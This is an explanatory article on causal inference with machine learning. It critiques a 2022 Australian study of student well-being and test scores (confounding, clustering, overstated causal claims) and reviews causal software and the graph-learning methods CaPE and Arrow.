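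Bootstrap intervals measure how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, so they miss any error that is the same in every sample. If the data don't include parents' motivation, no resample will include it either, and all the curves will be wrong in the same direction. Most regularisation bias goes undetected for the same reason. Ridge with a penalty of 0.1 per sample gave an estimate of 0.30 in the teacher example, where the true effect is 0.20. With 1,000 students and noise of variance 1 in Y, a bootstrap interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.37 and exclude the true value. More students would only narrow it around 0.30. The interval does reflect any variation in the bias between resamples, such as when the search sets a different penalty in each one.

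It also does not cover the choice between kinds of model. Zhao and Hastie fitted three models to data on 398 cars, and the models gave conflicting results for how acceleration affects fuel economy. Comparing several models is a sensible check, and Cárdenas, Lattimore and colleagues (2022) plotted three side by side in *Youth well-being predicts later academic success*.

Permutation importance is the easiest output to misread. The software shuffles one column at random and records how much worse the predictions become. This measures how much the model relies on the column, which isn't the same as the effect of changing it. In the teacher example, shuffling T raises the squared error by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 for a model with both inputs and the correct coefficients. A model that leaves out family background has a slope of 1.0, and its error rises by 2. The importance of teacher experience is therefore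 25 times as large in the confounded model, though its true effect is still 0.2. The measure also has no sign, so a harmful treatment can rank as high as a helpful one. An analyst can still use it to check whether the model barely uses T.

### Other causal software in 2026

Three better-known Python libraries cover more of the work. Wang and Rozelle (2026), in *StatsPAI*, say DoWhy is strongest on identification and testing assumptions, EconML on effects that differ between people, and DoubleML on a well-defined family of double machine learning methods. They develop a competing package, but the libraries' own documentation supports their description.

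In PyWhy's DoWhy, the user supplies a causal graph, and the software checks whether the effect is identifiable, estimates it and then tries to refute the estimate. One refutation test adds a random variable as if it were a common cause, which should leave the estimate almost unchanged. Passing this test doesn't rule out an unmeasured confounder. Microsoft Research's EconML includes S-learners, T-learners and double machine learning, and most of its methods provide confidence intervals. DoubleML has two partially linear models and two interactive ones, and one of each type uses an instrumental variable.

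| Library | Main purpose | Latest release |
|---|---|---|
| cinspect | Plotting effects from scikit-learn models | No published release |
| DoWhy | Identifying effects from a graph and testing the estimates | 0.14, November 2025 |
| EconML | Estimating how effects differ between people | 0.17.0, July 2026 |
| DoubleML | Double machine learning with statistical inference | 0.11.4, August 2026 |

Users install cinspect by copying its code from GitHub. Its documentation, Gradient Institute's *Welcome to Causal Inspection's documentation!* (2023), lists eight modules and has a 2023 copyright notice. The lack of numbered releases makes it harder for researchers to record which version produced a result, or to know whether the code works with the current version of scikit-learn.

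For a new study, DoWhy is better for checking identification, and EconML or DoubleML for estimating the effect. But DoubleML's partially linear models give a single slope for T, so an analyst who expects a curve still has a reason to plot partial dependence. The calculation is simple to reproduce with scikit-learn's partial dependence function and a loop that resamples the data and refits the whole pipeline.

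## The study of student well-being and its assumed causal graph

In 2022 Steinberg and Lattimore published a study with two psychology researchers at the Australian National University (ANU), Diana Cárdenas and Katherine Reynolds. They estimated how students' well-being affects their later results in NAPLAN, Australia's national school tests. Well-being is the treatment (T) and the test score is the outcome (Y). Lattimore and Steinberg are listed as equal contributors.

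### Data and controls

The study appears to come from Gradient Institute's project with the education directorate of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), around Canberra. According to *Using causal machine learning to better understand the factors behind school student outcomes*, the directorate and the Australian National University had collected detailed records on students, families and staff. The institute also used these records to estimate how school staff and leadership affect well-being and test results. Cárdenas and colleagues say only that their data came from "an Australian state/territory", but their records and question match those of the ACT project.

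Students filled in a survey in September of grade 8, between 2016 and 2018, and sat the grade 9 tests the following May. The survey had separate scales for depression, anxiety and positive feelings, which the researchers combined into one well-being index. After matching the surveys to the test records, they had about 3,400 students from 19 high schools.

They adjusted for 40 background variables (X) describing the student (age, sex, disability, language at home), the family (parents' education and occupation) and the school (socio-economic standing, teacher experience, how staff rate its climate). The most important is probably the student's NAPLAN score from grade 7, which stands in for ability and for whatever the school had already contributed. The researchers gave each category its own column and added columns to flag missing answers, which turned the 40 variables into 141 columns.

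### Results from five models

The researchers compared five methods because they could not know in advance whether the effect of well-being was linear, and no single method avoids both regularisation bias and mis-specification bias. Bayesian ridge, a ridge regression that learns its penalty from the data, assumes every relationship is linear. Two-stage ridge and double machine learning allow nonlinear effects for the controls but assume that the effect of well-being (T) is linear. Kernel regression, which fits smooth curves, and boosted trees allow every relationship to be nonlinear. These two methods and Bayesian ridge are more exposed to regularisation bias than two-stage ridge and double machine learning.

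The table gives α, with 95% intervals, for the three models with a linear treatment effect. The units are standard deviations of test score per standard deviation of well-being or depression.

| Effect | Bayesian ridge | Two-stage ridge | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being on numeracy | 0.029 (0.009 to 0.050) | 0.033 (0.005 to 0.061) | 0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Well-being on reading | 0.014 (−0.009 to 0.036) | 0.020 (−0.011 to 0.051) | 0.019 (−0.005 to 0.043) |
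| Depression on numeracy | −0.044 (−0.064 to −0.024) | −0.045 (−0.072 to −0.018) | −0.048 (−0.068 to −0.028) |
| Depression on reading | −0.039 (−0.061 to −0.017) | −0.033 (−0.062 to −0.003) | −0.043 (−0.068 to −0.017) |

The effect of a one standard deviation increase in well-being is about 2.2 NAPLAN points in numeracy. Students gained 42.5 points on average between grades 7 and 9, so the effect is about 5% of two years' progress, or roughly five weeks. For reading, all three intervals include zero. A one standard deviation decrease in depression is associated with about 3 more points in numeracy and 2.5 in reading. Anxiety and positive feelings had no significant effect on their own.

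The result for depression is the sturdier one. The researchers tested four measures (the index and its three parts) against two tests. With eight comparisons, a strict correction lowers the p-value needed for significance from 0.05 to about 0.006. The effect of depression on numeracy passes in all three models, while the effect of the index passes only in Bayesian ridge. (The abstract gives p = 0.013 for depression and numeracy, but the 0.0012 in the results table is the figure that fits the estimate and its standard error.)

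The kernel regression and the boosted trees gave nearly straight partial dependence curves over 50 bootstrap refits. Cárdenas and colleagues conclude that there is no critical level at which depression harms scores most. Allowing for curved relationships between the controls and scores also improved prediction little. For numeracy, the typical prediction error was 38.99 points with two-stage ridge and 39.18 with the all-linear Bayesian ridge, a difference of about half a percent.

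### Could something else explain the result?

The grade 7 test took place 16 months before the survey. Anything that changed in between and affects both mood and scores, such as parents separating, an illness or bullying, is a possible hidden confounder. Schoolwork is another, because a student who starts to fall behind in maths in grade 8 may become unhappy as a result, and would probably score lower in grade 9 even without the unhappiness.

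Such a confounder would not have to be very strong. The bias from omitting it is its effect on scores multiplied by its association with well-being, both measured among students with the same values of the controls. If the true effect were zero, and both of these links were 0.18 standard deviations, the estimate would be 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032, almost all of the two-stage result. For depression and numeracy, each link would need to be about 0.21. Family turmoil could plausibly have links that strong, although the grade 7 score already accounts for much of the effect of any long-standing problem.

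No analyst can rule this out from the data, because ignorability is untestable. The study also needs the treatment to have no hidden versions with different effects, an assumption that *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) lists. This assumption fits well-being badly, because a school cannot set a student's well-being directly. It can offer counselling or reduce homework, and both might raise well-being by the same amount but have quite different effects on maths scores. Even with a correct α, a school would therefore not know what a particular programme would achieve.

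Many students are also missing from the analysis. Of the 7,887 students with at least one NAPLAN score, only half had matching survey data, and just over 80% took each test. The numeracy analysis covers 3,368 students, or 43%. The survey was optional, and some schools worked harder than others to get students to answer. If unhappy students tended to respond only when they were doing well at school, the sample would understate a real effect. Other patterns of non-response would exaggerate it, and we can't tell from the matched data which pattern occurred. The most depressed students may also be among the most likely to skip a survey, which weakens the conclusion that there is no critical level.

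### Standard errors with 19 schools

For two-stage ridge, Cárdenas and colleagues used the ordinary OLS formula for the standard error, which treats students as independent. Students at the same school share teachers and events, so each additional student from a school adds less information than the formula assumes. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ_Tρ_Y,

where m is the number of students per school, here about 177. ρ_T and ρ_Y are the shares of the remaining variation in well-being and in scores that lie between schools rather than within them. If both were 5%, the factor would be 1.44 and the standard error would be 1.2 times as large. With only 19 schools, the 95% interval for well-being and numeracy would then run from about −0.003 to 0.069 and include zero. The interval for depression would still exclude it. The 5% is only an illustration, and the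 school-level controls should reduce the true figure, but an analysis that allowed for clustering would have settled the matter.

The researchers stratified their cross-validation folds by school to stop the models from overfitting to school-level values. But stratified folds contain students from every school, so cross-validation never tested how well the models predict scores at a school absent from the training data.

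### Was ordinary regression impossible?

Cárdenas and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that OLS and standard hierarchical models are "unable to yield effect estimates in these conditions". With 3,368 students and 141 controls, OLS has more than 3,200 degrees of freedom left. Adding 141 useless columns would raise the variance of α̂ by about 4%, according to the variance formula from the section on regularisation. The simulation in Steinberg and Lattimore's post, by contrast, had up to 300 confounders for 500 people.

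Overlap among the controls makes little difference to this, because it affects α̂ only if the controls together predict well-being closely. The analyst can drop any exact duplicate columns without losing information. The published figures imply that the controls explain about 65% of the variation in numeracy scores. If they also explained up to a quarter of the variation in well-being, OLS would have a standard error of 0.010 to 0.012, compared with 0.010 for Bayesian ridge and double machine learning and 0.014 for two-stage ridge.

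The better argument for machine learning is that the researchers didn't know beforehand whether the relationships were curved. They checked and found that the relationships mostly weren't. An OLS estimate beside the others in the main results would have shown how much difference the newer methods made.

### From "predicts" to "causal"

The researchers use the cautious word "predicts" in their title and state that the results depend on their causal assumptions. But later in the discussion they write that machine learning "provides assurance that it is subjective well-being that is impacting" on performance. Machine learning can't provide that assurance, since it adjusts only for measured variables.

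The publicity made stronger claims than the paper. Gradient Institute's *Machine learning helps find links between youth well-being and academic success* announced "clear evidence supporting a causal relationship" for the first time. It also described the 141 columns as "140 background factors" and named depression as the primary driver, although Cárdenas and colleagues had written that they would need a larger sample to say that with confidence. *Happier kids get better test results*, in the university's magazine, ANU Reporter, called the effect of depression large, though it is less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. It quotes Steinberg only on the method, saying that the amount and complexity of the data required a new approach.

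The researchers list other limitations, but not hidden confounders. They followed students for only seven to eight months, and they knew of no thorough analysis of how these machine learning methods behave when some variables describe students and others describe schools. They also warn that test scores capture only one dimension of what students learn.

### Learning the graph

The researchers also assumed the causal graph and learned none of its arrows from the data. In its simplified form, the graph has arrows from the background variables to well-being and test scores, and from well-being to test scores. A graph with an extra node for "struggling with maths in grade 8", and arrows from it to both well-being and test scores, would imply that their estimate is biased.

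Causal discovery is the attempt to learn the graph from data. It is difficult because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are related, but become unrelated among cases with the same B. The same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if B causes both A and C. The number of possible graphs is also very large, about 3 × 10²² for 11 variables. Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Real World*, writes that most methods assume the data can identify the true graph, which "rarely holds cleanly in practice". He has since worked on two ways of dealing with this problem at CSIRO.

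### CaPE: asking an expert

One way is to ask someone who knows the subject. In the teacher example, an interview with a teacher supplied part of the graph. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, developed a method called CaPE that chooses which questions to ask and allows for wrong answers:

1. Use any causal discovery method to generate several hundred or more candidate graphs that fit the data, and give them equal weight.
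2. Pick two variables and ask the expert whether the first directly causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither.
3. Multiply each graph's weight by the probability that the expert would give this answer if that graph were true, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat with the next question. When a few graphs hold most of the weight, copy them in proportion to their weights and make small random changes to keep some variety.

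In step 3, the expert is more likely to notice a strong effect than a weak one. For step 2, CaPE scores each possible question by its expected information gain:

EIG = H(average prediction) − average of H(each graph's prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the answer is hard to predict. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that comes from the expert's own unreliability, so a question scores well when the candidate graphs predict different answers, each with high confidence.

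Suppose an expert gives the right answer 80% of the time and each of the two wrong answers 10% of the time. If half the weight is on graphs in which A causes B and half on graphs in which B causes A, the three answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The gain is 0.949 − 0.639 = 0.310. If all the graphs agree about A and B, the gain is zero and the question isn't worth asking. When the expert answers that A causes B, the weight on those graphs rises from 0.50 to 0.89. If that answer is wrong, the true graph still has some weight, and later answers can restore the rest.

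Bonilla and colleagues tested CaPE on a standard dataset of measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells. They used a published reference network with 17 arrows to simulate the expert. The table shows the average number of errors, meaning arrows to add, remove or reverse. The average was about 29 at the start.

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaPE | 25.6 | 23.3 | 17.8 | 15.1 |
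| Random questions | 25.8 | 23.8 | 21.5 | 17.3 |

Choosing the questions well helped most at around 20 questions. Eleven variables form only 55 pairs, so after 40 questions even random questioning has covered much of the graph. The remaining 15 errors are still many, since a graph with no arrows would have 17, though it would also miss every true arrow. CaPE's F1 score rose from about 0.22 to 0.60. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the method finds.

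In other simulations, the expert reversed 15% of the arrows, answered "neither" in 20% of the cases that called for an arrow, or was much less reliable overall. CaPE remained better than or comparable to the alternatives, though every method learned more slowly from the least reliable experts. Bonilla and colleagues assume that the right answer is always more likely than any particular wrong one. Teachers who share a mistaken belief about their students would violate this assumption, and asking them more questions would then make CaPE more confident in the wrong graph. People may also make mistakes that no simulated expert makes, so a test with human experts would be more useful than further simulations.

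### Arrow: predicting the whole graph

Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used no expert in *Arrow*. Steinberg is one of the four authors. Arrow is a neural network that reads a table of data and predicts the entire graph in one step. To train it, they generated more than 100 million artificial tasks. For each task, they started with a random graph and used it to produce a table with 100 to 2,000 rows and 2 to 100 variables. They adjusted the network to predict the graph from the table.

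For each pair of variables j and k, Arrow predicts the probability ν of a direct link. It also gives every variable a score s for how early it comes in the causal order. The probability of an arrow from j to k is

ν × 1 / (1 + e^−(s_j − s_k)).

With ν = 0.9 and a score difference of 2, this is 0.79 for the arrow and 0.11 for its reverse. The final graph keeps every link with ν above 0.5 and points it from the variable with the higher score to the one with the lower score. The graph can't contain loops, because the score falls along every arrow.

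On data simulated from a network of 46 *E. coli* genes with 70 true arrows, Arrow made 0.59 times as many errors as an empty graph would. DAGMA, the best of five other methods, made 0.70 times as many. Arrow took 0.01 seconds and DAGMA took 4.7. On MAGIC-NIAB, a network of 44 variables, Arrow hardly improved on the empty graph, making 0.98 times as many errors.

Real data were harder still. On samples of 100 cells from the protein dataset, Arrow made the fewest errors of the six methods, but still 1.06 times as many as an empty graph. Its F1 was 0.27. (CaPE's 0.60 is not comparable, because its simulated expert had access to the reference network.) At this accuracy, researchers can use Arrow's output to find possible causal links to investigate, but a school system shouldn't use it to choose its controls. Thompson and colleagues likewise recommend using Arrow with subject expertise.

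Arrow also would not suit the well-being study as it stands. The study has more control columns (141) and students (3,368) than Arrow was trained on, and its data mix categories with numbers, which Thompson and colleagues list among the conditions that may make Arrow's predictions worse.

### Causal sufficiency

Both methods assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Unrecorded trouble with maths would make well-being and test scores correlated, and a method that assumes sufficiency may well produce an arrow from one to the other to account for this. An expert using CaPE could answer "neither", but the graph still could not represent the hidden cause.

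Sufficiency is a stronger assumption than ignorability, which the well-being study relied on, because it requires the common causes of every pair of variables in the graph to be measured, not just those of T and Y. An analyst who doubts ignorability therefore has more reason to doubt sufficiency. Bonilla and colleagues point to a competing method from 2025 that also uses an expert's answers, but its graphs have two-headed arrows, which can represent a hidden common cause. Thompson and colleagues name handling hidden confounding as one of the most immediate extensions of Arrow.

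Steinberg is continuing the work on schools. His CSIRO profile lists an ACT Government grant for 2025–2026, "Causal discovery on linked datasets for improving wellbeing", and an Australian Research Council grant for 2026–2029 on student well-being and "high-impact school practices". Linked datasets could supply some of the confounders the 2022 study lacked. Focusing on particular school practices would also give T a clearer meaning, because a school can adopt or drop a practice but can't directly set how its students feel.
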